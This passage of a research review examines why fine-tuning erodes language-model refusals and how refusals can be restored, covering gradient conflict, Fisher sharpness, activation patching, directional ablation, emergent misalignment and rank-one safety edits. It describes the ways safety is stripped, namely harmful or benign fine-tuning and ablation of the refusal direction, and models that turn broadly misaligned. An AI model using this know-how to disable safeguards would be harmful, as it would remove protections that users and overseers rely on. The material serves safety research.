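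Some of these gaps could be due to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The 10-point gap between the released Llama and the version with 256 examples is about as large as that range, and Guo and colleagues used only two seeds. But the gap was in the same direction for both models and on a second benign dataset, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

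The team doesn't explain why a little extra safety data might reduce durability. If the 256 examples were very similar, they may have taught the model a narrow way of refusing that partly replaced the more varied refusals from its original training. Training on a more varied set of the same size would test this.

The team got a similar result when they added safety to Llama using DPO on safety preferences instead of supervised fine-tuning. That model also started at 0%, then rose to 67.0% after 100 benign examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

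### Why a perfect score predicts so little

A model that only narrowly favours refusal on every request can have the same 0% attack success rate as one that favours it overwhelmingly, even though a much smaller change in the weights would make the first model comply. Once the rate reaches zero, it can't measure further improvement, including any difference between training on 256 and 10,000 safety examples.

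Zero harmful answers to 330 requests is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9% on similar requests (at 95% confidence). The rate can be far higher on other requests. When Guo and colleagues tested the version with 10,000 extra examples on requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, about 9.5% of attacks succeeded.

On the same benchmark, the released model began with an attack success rate of about 55%. The extra training cut it to 9.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples brought it back to 53%, so the fine-tuning removed little beyond the added safety. On the original 330 requests, the released Llama started at 6.2%, and fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% after the extra training to 59.6%. The team presents the two benchmarks as consistent, and both do show that the extra safety is fragile. However, only the results on the original requests suggest that the original safety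 also collapsed.

Adding the 10,000 refusals also lowered Llama's score on MMLU from 68.6% to 63.1%, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 82.2% to 72.5%. Qwen lost less than 3 points on each.

### How typical is the collapse?

In most other experiments with randomly chosen benign data, the damage was much smaller. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 random benign examples with the same main training settings as Guo and colleagues, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 13.0%. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found no increase in the same model's average harmfulness rating, which was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after, on a scale from 1 to 5.

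Llama 2 may be more durable than Llama 3.1. But in a separate study, *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) also applied plain benign fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on the same 330 requests. Safe answers fell from 92.1% to 79.4%, a real loss but much smaller than a 75.4% attack success rate would imply. Harmless conversations also barely affected the original Llama 3 8B in the probe-training study.

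Training choices probably account for some of the difference. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the safety loss often comes from poor optimisation choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. But *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model, which started out as the least safe of those tested, still lost a substantial amount of safety at a conservative learning rate.

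Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the released Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The fall of nearly 14 points after 100 examples suggests that the training disrupted the model quite broadly, although Guo and colleagues fairly describe this loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. The slightly lower attack success rate after 5,000 examples might mean that the model had become worse at helping with anything.

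The LoRA runs avoid most of this problem. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama with 256 extra safety examples scored 64.5% on MMLU, 2 points below its starting score. Its attack success rate, however, rose from 0% to 58.8%. This is the study's clearest evidence that benign fine-tuning can erode safety while leaving general ability almost intact.

### Gradient conflict

Why should training on harmless text make a model more harmful? One explanation looks at the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the weights. Let g₁ be the gradient for a benign example and g₂ the gradient for a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. After one small training step on the benign example, with learning rate η, the loss on the harmful answer falls by about

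η · (g₁ · g₂)

If g₁ = (1, 2), g₂ = (2, 1) and η = 0.01, the dot product is 4 and the loss on the harmful answer falls by 0.04. The harmful answer becomes more likely, although the model was not trained on it. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, the step would make the harmful answer less likely.

He et al. used this idea to rank benign examples, placing highest those with gradients similar to those of harmful answers and dissimilar to those of safe answers to the same requests. Training on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 66.5%, about as high as training on 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). Training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples gave 3.8%. Since all three sets were the same size, the difference must have come from the choice of examples.

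*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the explanation by intervening on the gradients. Whenever the gradient for the user's task pointed against a gradient for safe behaviour, the method removed the conflicting component before updating the weights. Safety stayed stable with this method but declined under the others. However, a quarter of the training data was harmful, so the result shows less about entirely benign data.

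Guo and colleagues argue that conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it. They compared 100 benign examples that should conflict little with safety with 100 random ones. When they selected the low-conflict examples with a ranking based on the work of He and colleagues, attack success rates were still 52.7% to 54.6% across the three versions of Llama, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. When they used a ranking from Guan and colleagues, the rates were 61.8% to 70.6%. For the version with 10,000 extra refusals, the low-conflict examples from this second ranking did more damage than random ones, 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

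It is doubtful that the selected examples had little conflict with safety, which weakens this evidence. The paper describes its first ranking as comparing benign examples only with harmful answers. He et al. had tried a ranking of that kind, and it failed. Its lowest-ranked examples, which should have been the safest, gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from its highest-ranked ones. The rate for the lowest-ranked examples dropped to 3.8% only when the team also compared examples with safe answers. So the rates of 52.7% to 54.6% could reflect a poor ranking instead of damage that occurs without conflict. Repeating the test with both comparisons would help settle this.

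The size of the updates may matter as well as their direction. Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in two benign datasets, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on the original answers. A model already gives high probability to text it wrote, so training on that text changes the weights less. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) similarly suggests that large updates at the first few tokens of benign answers disrupt refusals.

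### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly teaches a model how to route information it already has. In their account, the middle layers represent a request as harmful, and late layers route that representation to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning would then disrupt the route but leave the representation intact. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented them as harmful internally. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* also found that safety training only minimally changes the weights of a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

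The team's first line of evidence uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. If the weights move a small distance a in some direction, the predictions change by about

½ · λ · a²

as measured by KL divergence. Here λ is the Fisher information in that direction, which the team calls sharpness. A move of 0.1 changes the predictions by 0.5 in a direction with λ = 100, but by only 0.005 in one with λ = 1. A model is therefore fragile in its sharp directions and tolerant in its flat ones.

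To estimate λ, the team computed the gradient of each response's log probability, using refusals to 100 harmful requests and correct answers to 100 science questions. On average, the sharpest direction in each part of the starting model accounted for 49.1% of the measured sharpness for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. In one of the last layers, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Refusal seems to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does.

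Adding 10,000 refusals reduced the largest λ for safety about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. The largest λ for science questions rose 1.2-fold in the same matrix. The team concludes that fine-tuning makes the computation that produces refusals fragile again in the last layer.

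The sharpening could be a symptom of lost refusals instead of their cause, because the team estimates λ from squared gradients, which grow as the refusal becomes less likely. If a token's probability p falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the gradient, which scales with 1 − p, becomes 3.3 times as large, and its square about 11 times. The hundredfold reduction after safety training could likewise mean that the model had learned to predict those refusals very well. This doesn't explain why sharpness moved in opposite directions in the middle and last layers, so the location of the change may still be informative. Measuring sharpness throughout fine-tuning would show whether it rises before refusals begin to fail.

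*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival theory, also using Fisher information, in which safety lies in a few sharp directions. In this theory, benign training may start at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends its path towards them. If the distance travelled along them grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, then early damage grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

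Guo and colleagues instead found that extra safety training made the model flatter. Both findings can be true, because a model can have low sharpness overall and still have most of it in a few directions. But the theories disagree about how damage begins, and no decisive test supports either one. Springer and colleagues found that overlap with the sharp directions helped distinguish dangerous datasets from benign ones after full fine-tuning, but not clearly after LoRA.

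If sharpness were the cause, training that keeps the model in flatter regions should protect it. Guo and colleagues tried one such method, ASAM, while training on 100 benign examples. In the versions trained on 10,000 extra refusals, it reduced the attack success rate from 67.5% to 24.5% for Qwen but only from 59.6% to 42.1% for Llama. LoRA protected both models better, but it restricts updates throughout the network, so we can't conclude from this that the last layer is responsible.

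### Can a last-layer patch locate the cause?

The team next used a logit lens to examine what the model computes when it answers a harmful request. A logit lens converts the activation after any layer directly into scores for possible next tokens, skipping the remaining layers. They calculated a margin at the position where the answer begins by subtracting the highest score among compliance tokens from the highest score among refusal tokens, so a positive margin favours refusal.

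In Llama trained on 10,000 extra refusals, the refusal score grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This supports the view that fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it, although the lens shows only which tokens an activation favours, not what caused the outcome.

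To test for causes, the team copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one as both processed the same request. They measured how much of the difference between the two models' margins each copy restored:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in margin between them. For example, if the fine-tuned model had a margin of −4 and the safe model +6, an effect of this size would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to +5.69, restoring 9.69 of the 10 points. Copying in the opposite direction turned the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the computation in the last layer is the main cause of the change.

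The 96.9% figure can't support that conclusion by itself. The activation after the last layer contains the result of all the model's earlier computation, and only a normalisation step and the matrix that produces token scores come after it. If those two parts were identical in both models, copying the activation would restore exactly 100% of the margin, whichever layers fine-tuning had changed. The missing 3.1% only shows that fine-tuning slightly changed the final steps too.

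Patches at earlier layers are more informative, because the fine-tuned model still has to process the copied activation. The team reports that the effect increased with depth and was largest at the last layer. If copying the activation just before the last layer restores much less of the margin, something in the last layer makes refusal less likely. That effect could still come from the layer's attention to earlier tokens, whose activations the team didn't replace. A more direct test would be to copy only the safe model's last-layer weights into the fine-tuned model and count how many refusals return.

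The routing and gradient-conflict explanations may both be right. Gradient conflict is about which examples push the model towards harmful answers, and routing is about where in the network that push takes effect. So an example could conflict with safety mainly through its effect on late layers.

### Recovery with ten examples

Training on 10 safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, returning the attack success rate to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had kept their internal representations of safety. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* takes a different approach but similarly argues that fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

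Refusals also returned without any training. When the team started the model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.85% for Llama with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% for the version with 10,000. The team argues that the rest of the refusal must still be in the model, because the prefix adds no knowledge about safety. But apologies often introduce refusals in ordinary text too, so a model with no safety training might also continue the prefix with a refusal. Testing such a model would have been a useful control. The gap between 34.85% and 2.12% is stronger evidence, because both versions received the same prefix. It suggests that the larger set of safety examples had a more lasting effect, even though both versions had lost most of their refusals.

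The recovered models were safe by the same narrow measure as before. Recovery changed MMLU scores little, but the fully fine-tuned Llama already scored too low to fall much further. The version with 256 extra examples scored 30.6% before recovery and 32.7% after. In the fully fine-tuned versions with 10,000 extra refusals, recovery lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. These tests have fixed answer options, so they may not show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

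The study reports no second round of benign fine-tuning on the recovered models, so it's unclear whether their safety is more or less durable than the layered safety they had lost. It also doesn't show that recovery is faster than the original learning. The released Llama went from 6.2% to 0% with 256 safety examples, but the study reports no results with fewer examples for that first step, so 10 might have been enough then too.

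## Why a second round of alignment is faster than the first

Guo and colleagues restored a model's refusals with ten safety examples, but they didn't measure how few would have been enough the first time. That comparison requires control over both rounds of training, which Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) had in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained base models to answer harmful requests safely, reversed that training, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models learned in the final one, even though the reversal had returned their safety scores to their starting level.

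### Align, reverse, align again

The team ran the safety experiments on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, because the instruct versions' earlier safety training would have confounded the results. They excluded Qwen3 8B because even its base version had some safety training. Before the experiments, they fine-tuned both models on ordinary instruction data so that the models could answer requests.

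In stage one, each model trained on safe answers written by another model. In stage two, it trained on unsafe answers, and in stage three, it trained on the stage-one data again. Throughout, a separate judge model measured the share of each model's answers that were safe.

To compare the speed of stages one and three fairly, both need to start from about the same safety score. If a model answered safely 40% of the time before stage one, rose to 90%, and fell only to 60% during the reversal, it would reach 90% again sooner simply because it had less far to go. For each length of stage one, the team therefore started stage three from the stage-two checkpoint whose score was closest to the model's original score. This rules out a head start in the score, so any difference in speed has to come from something the score doesn't capture.

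Longer training in stage one led to faster learning in stage three in all four settings: safety, broad misalignment caused by narrow training, and two with film reviews, which the models first learned to write either positively or negatively. The paper plots these speeds as curves and gives no single figure for the gain. It also reports more direct evidence of what survived, a residue of the stage-one training in the models at the matched checkpoints. The size of this residue depended on how long stage one had lasted.

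Models matched on average safety score can still differ in other ways. One might answer every request safely half of the time, while another always answers safely on half of the requests and never on the rest. Both score 50%, but training can change the first model's behavior much more easily.

### The driving force and the rebound force

Huang and colleagues define the alignment score as the probability that a model gives a safe answer to a randomly chosen request, and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. The simplest version of their theory treats an answer as a single choice between possible openings. It also assumes that training on one opening directly changes the model's raw score for that opening alone, which they call the identity kernel. In the full theory, the kernel describes how training on each token affects the scores of all the others.

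If s is the probability of a safe answer and η the learning rate, one step changes s by about

η · s(1 − s) · (driving force + rebound force)

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s = 0.5, 0.09 when s = 0.9 and about 0.01 when s = 0.99, so a given force moves the model most when s is 0.5.

The driving force depends on the training data:

driving force = Σ (aᵢ − uᵢ) · dᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of the model's safe answers that use opening i, uᵢ is the share of its unsafe answers that do, and dᵢ is the share of the training data that does. The force is positive when the data resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones.

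The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers:

rebound force = −s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ uᵢ²

This happens because each training step lowers the raw score of every opening in proportion to its current probability, so in a mostly safe model the safe openings usually lose the most. The sums of squares measure how concentrated the answers are. For example, Σ aᵢ² is 1 if all safe answers use one refusal template, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if they use ten equally likely openings.

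Suppose a model has s = 0.9 and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 if the model has a single refusal template, and −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 if it has ten safe openings. The table also shows what happens if training continues on the same refusals.

| | One refusal template | Ten equally likely openings |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound force | −0.89 | −0.08 |
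| Driving force from more of the same refusals | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| Net force from more of the same refusals | +0.11 | +0.02 |

If the next training data resembled neither the safe nor the unsafe answers, the driving force would be zero and the model with one template would lose safety about 11 times as fast. But the last row shows that it would also gain safety faster if the refusals continued. In this simple case, narrow data makes safety easier both to gain and to lose, partly because a model with ten openings has to learn each one separately. In a real network, training on one refusal also makes similar refusals more likely, so variety should slow learning less.

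The team tested the effect of narrowness by varying the safe answers in stage one, from a fixed refusal template to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied answers reached higher safety scores and, when compared at the same score, lost safety more slowly. This fits the suggestion that the 256 extra refusals in the study by Guo and colleagues reduced durability because they were too alike.

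Narrow safety also faded faster when stage two used ordinary instruction data instead of unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues chose this data because it should have little direct effect on safety, which would isolate the rebound. However, they had already fine-tuned the models on the same dataset before stage one. If models adapt faster to data they have already been trained on, as the study's main result suggests, that effect may not have been small.

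### How the same score can hide a faster learner

According to the theory, re-alignment is faster because the driving force is larger. Suppose a model answers safely 30% of the time and spreads its safe answers evenly over ten openings, only one of which appears in the training data. The driving force is then 0.1. Now suppose that training and a reversal bring the model back to 30%, but 80% of its safe answers use the trained opening. The driving force is then 0.8.

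If the unsafe answers are again spread over ten other openings, the rebound force changes from +0.04 to −0.12. The net force still grows from 0.14 to 0.68, so the model learns nearly five times as fast from the same score. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect.

In this example, the model has kept a preference for one way of refusing but no extra tendency to refuse, so rather little of its safety has survived. Because stage three reuses the data from stage one, the experiment can't distinguish memory of particular answers from a more general effect of safety training. The test would be more informative if stage three used safe answers in a new style or about different kinds of harm.

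The experiments also don't measure the two forces. In a real language model, these depend on the probabilities of a vast number of possible answers and on how training on each token affects the others, which is too much to compute. The team presents its results as consistent with the theory. It limits the theory to supervised fine-tuning with limited data, where the relative structure of the kernel should stay roughly stable, and leaves open whether this holds at industrial scale.

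### A pull back towards pre-training

The idea of a rebound comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term more narrowly to mean a return to the behaviour a model learned in pre-training. The paper calls the underlying tendency elasticity. Its theory treats a language model as a compression program, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. In the theory, a model is trained on a large pre-training dataset, then a small alignment dataset, then an even smaller dataset that disturbs it. This last step worsens the model's fit to each of the two earlier datasets in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

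The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. However, the derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training, which a theory of re-alignment has to include.

In their main test, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on smaller numbers of unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed. In further experiments, larger models and models with more pre-training lost safety faster at first. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the pattern occurs because more alignment takes a model further from its stable pre-trained state, which strengthens the pull back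 toward it.

The result was somewhat different for Huang and colleagues, whose models returned rapidly to the baseline however long stage one had lasted. Under their formula, a safer model doesn't always revert faster. If safe and unsafe answers are equally concentrated and the driving force is zero, the score falls fastest at about 79%. At 99% it falls only about a seventh as fast as at 90%, because the factor s(1 − s) is so small there.

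Ji and colleagues also tested whether models resist alignment in the first place. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each one on answers from another. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.228 compared with 0.271 for the first and third checkpoints of Llama 3 8B on safety data. Others were negligible, such as 0.2320 compared with 0.2327 for the second and third checkpoints of Llama 2 13B. The lower loss may mean only that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

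Elasticity can explain why safety disappears quickly, but not why it returns quickly. A model that had fully returned to its pre-trained state should need as much training as it did the first time. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that elasticity alone doesn't explain the residue at their matched checkpoints.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) used a model's training history to compute a reversion direction, which points towards a stand-in for the behaviour that an earlier and larger phase of training had established. As the model was fine-tuned further, its activations drifted increasingly in this direction. The cosine similarity between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20.

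All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for randomly oriented directions, but that threshold is easy to pass because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Poppi and Lukas got better evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction, which reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little effect on how well the model learned its task. The direction therefore seems to cause part of the loss of safety in their setup. They don't claim that it is the only safety direction, and they did not directly observe the pull that the earlier behaviour is supposed to exert.

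### Recovery from one example

If fine-tuning removes safety mainly by moving a model along a few directions, a small update in the opposite direction might restore it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruct models on 100 harmful examples, then tried to restore safety with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a brief refusal. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

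| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Recovery also worked after benign fine-tuning. Learning to write database queries raised Llama's attack success rate from 1.5% to 18.5%, and the single safety example brought it down to zero while the model's score on the new task stayed at 98.3. Recovery for GPT-4.1 used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 12.4% to zero, and its scores on tests of knowledge and conversation barely changed.

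Recovery took more work than the phrase "one example" suggests. The team trained the models on the example for ten passes, after choosing it from 256 candidates with a method that compares the repaired model's predictions on harmful requests with the original safe model's. Someone with only the damaged model could not use this method. The result shows that one well-chosen example can be enough, but a random one might be less effective.

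The differences between the three models may be more informative than the number of examples. All three complied with nearly every request after harmful fine-tuning, but realignment brought each model's attack success rate slightly below its original level. Mistral remained the least safe and Llama the safest, which would have no obvious explanation if the example had taught a new, general habit of refusing. This suggests that realignment restored something specific to each model's earlier training. However, some models may learn refusals more easily than others. Giving the same example to versions that had never learned to refuse could test this.

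Zhang and colleagues explain the speed by the structure of the safety-training gradient. It lies mostly in a few directions, and the main ones point almost opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. Harmful fine-tuning and recovery would then move a model in opposite directions along much the same path. This explains why so little data can repair a model, but it also suggests that a little data could damage it again.

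### Re-aligning models after emergent misalignment

Other good behaviour can return as quickly as refusal does. Training on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning such a model on a few hundred benign samples restored its alignment.

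The team compared the models' activations before and after the harmful training and found several features that correspond to a "misaligned persona". One of these, a toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Broad misalignment may therefore depend on a change to a few general features. If so, benign samples wouldn't have to correct each bad behaviour separately.

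*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* provides more support for this view, because misalignment behaved much like a switch in its experiments. Adding a single direction to a normal chat model's activations made it misaligned, and ablating the direction from a misaligned model re-aligned it. Ablating a direction taken from one misaligned model could even re-align others trained on different data.

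Re-aligning a model may not exactly reverse the process that misaligned it, however. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers looked for features that could re-align a misaligned model. The misaligned persona features could push a model in either direction, but many of the best re-aligning features did little to misalign the original model when the researchers pushed against them. The researchers suggest that the first group drives misalignment and the second protects against it.

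A model could recover because training strengthened its protective features, while the features that drive misalignment remained available. This would fit what Huang and colleagues found when they reversed the usual order of their experiment and trained models on misaligned answers, then benign ones, then misaligned ones again. The benign stage corrected the misaligned behaviour in a few steps, but a few steps of retraining on misaligned answers then brought it back in full.

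### A deep trace or an easy switch

Fast recovery is good evidence that something survived the harmful training, but it is harder to tell how much. The harmful training might break only one connection and leave most of the mechanisms for recognising danger and composing refusals intact. Or it might reverse a simple preference that a little safety training can reverse again. Both would produce rapid recovery. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which models quickly relearn facts they were supposed to have forgotten.

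Zhang and colleagues trained on one question about computer security, yet refusals returned across a test that covered many kinds of harm. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, so the models had not simply started refusing everything. The damaged models must still have had some way to tell harmful requests from others. This gives some support to the routing explanation, in which recognition of harm is durable but its link to refusal is easy to break and repair.

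The theory from Huang and colleagues treats safe and unsafe answers symmetrically, so a model that has practised unsafe answers should also relearn them more quickly. This makes the theory less reassuring for a developer who wants to restore a damaged model. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against judging alignment by behaviour alone. A model re-aligned after harmful fine-tuning could have a perfect safety score and still be easier to corrupt than a model with the same score that was never trained on harmful answers.

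Ablated models may differ in this respect. Directional ablation doesn't train a model to give unsafe answers, so it shouldn't leave the same kind of trace for an attacker to reactivate. But it might not leave enough of the old safety training for rehearsal priming to work. The ablated Llama 3 8B's slow progress under DPO is weak evidence of this.

But that training didn't repeat Llama's original refusals, so it wasn't a direct test of priming. A closer test would take an ablated model and a version of the same model that had never learned to refuse, and train both on the ablated model's former refusals. If both started from the same safety score and the ablated model learned faster, some of its original safety training would have survived the ablation.

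## Restoring refusal by putting its direction back

Restoring only the refusal direction tests what ablation left intact more directly than retraining the model, because training can also create something new. If refusals return at once, the parts of the model that turn this direction into a refusal must still work. Researchers have tried restoring it in a model's activations, one request at a time. They have also developed lasting repairs to the weights that need little or no training.

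### Restoring one component

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct unsafe in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and directional ablation. All six models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. The researchers then tried to repair each model by restoring only the component of its activations along the refusal direction.

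They ran the original model and the unsafe one on the same request and measured how far each activation extended along the original's refusal direction v. If a₀ is the original's value and a the unsafe model's, the patch replaces the unsafe model's activation h with

h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)v

With λ = 1, the patch sets the unsafe model's value along v to exactly the original's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if the original's value is 8 and the ablated model's is 0, the patch adds 8 units along v. Kabir and Tiganj tried different layers and values of λ and reported the best repair for each model.

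| Route | Refusal component left | Effect of restoring it | Model's own judgement of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Almost none | Strong recovery | Near the original's in Llama, weaker in Qwen |
| Reinforcement learning | Much of it | Partial recovery | Close to the original's |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Much less than after reinforcement learning | Almost none | Collapsed |

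The order of recovery was the same in both model families. The partial recovery after reinforcement learning is hard to interpret, because those models had kept much of the component and there was little for the patch to restore. The fine-tuned models are more informative, because they had lost more of the component and restoring it still hardly helped.

A patch can also cause refusals just by disturbing the model, so Kabir and Tiganj used random directions as controls. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding a harm direction to the activations restored some of the refusals that a prefilling attack had suppressed, but an unrelated direction of the same size produced a third to a half of the effect.

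*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures more precisely how much one component can restore. The study disabled the connections that build up the refusal signal, then restored only the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, for every token of the prompt. This recovered 94.2% of the lost preference for refusal. The later layers still had to turn the restored signal into that preference, whereas Guo and colleagues patched the last layer, which leaves the model almost nothing to compute afterwards. The 94.2% refers to the model's preference at the end of the prompt, not the answers it went on to write.

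### What must have survived

The strong recovery of the ablated models shows that the computation downstream of the refusal direction still works. It doesn't show that these models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the restored value a₀, which in effect sets how strongly to refuse each request, comes from the original model. A model that had lost this ability might still refuse correctly when given a₀.

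Kabir and Tiganj separately tested whether the models could recognise harm. They asked the models whether each harmful request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would give actionable guidance. The ablated Llama judged the requests almost as the original did, while the ablated Qwen had lost some of this ability. In Llama, ablation seems to have cut the link between recognising harm and refusing, and the patch restores that link, so the recovered refusal relies largely on the original mechanism.

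### Why the patch fails after fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning damaged much more than the refusal direction. It lowered Llama's score from 51.8% to 32.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from 71.7% to 49.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The ablated version scored 52.2% and 72.0%, respectively. The fine-tuned models' activations also differed most from the originals'. The restored signal may therefore reach later layers that no longer respond to it as before.

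The supervised runs used a much higher learning rate than the reinforcement learning did. Some of the damage may come from the size of the updates, so the result doesn't establish that putting the direction back always fails to restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning.

Another test in the study gave a less clear result. Kabir and Tiganj instructed the models to consider safety before answering and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The instruction lowered the rating from 5.0 to 1.0 for the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the one trained by supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuned models hardly respond to such reminders, but the fine-tuned Llama's rating fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly below the 2.7 for the Llama trained by reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper gave 4.78 instead of 2.5, so this result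 needs repeating.

A model can retain the information that separates harmful prompts from benign ones even when its answers show poor judgement. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a fixed probe to models after harmful fine-tuning and found that it could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models may therefore still have made this distinction internally, even though their answers didn't reflect it.

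### Rank-One Safety Injection

The patch needs the original model to run alongside the damaged one. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduced a permanent alternative, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which needs only the model under repair. It changes each weight matrix W that writes to the model's activations:

W′ = W + α · s · mᵀ

Here s is a safety direction of length 1, m is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edit changes the matrix's output from Wx to Wx + α(m·x)s, where m·x is the average entry of Wx. If Wx is (4, 1, −2), the average is 1, and with α = 0.1 the edit adds 0.1s.

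This formula doesn't test whether a request is harmful. If the average entry were negative, the edit would push the model away from refusal. The edit relies on the push having the right sign for typical inputs, and presumably on harmful requests already being closer to refusal than harmless ones.

To find s, the team used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the model's average activations on each kind, as Arditi and colleagues did. In a model that complies with both, this difference might have little to do with refusal. The team therefore put a system prompt before every instruction, telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and computed the direction from the resulting activations. They removed the prompt before testing the edited model.

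They tried this on four "uncensored" models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had used fine-tuning rather than ablation to make them ignore safety. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful instructions that received safe answers.

| Dolphin model | Before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, with s found without the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
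| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

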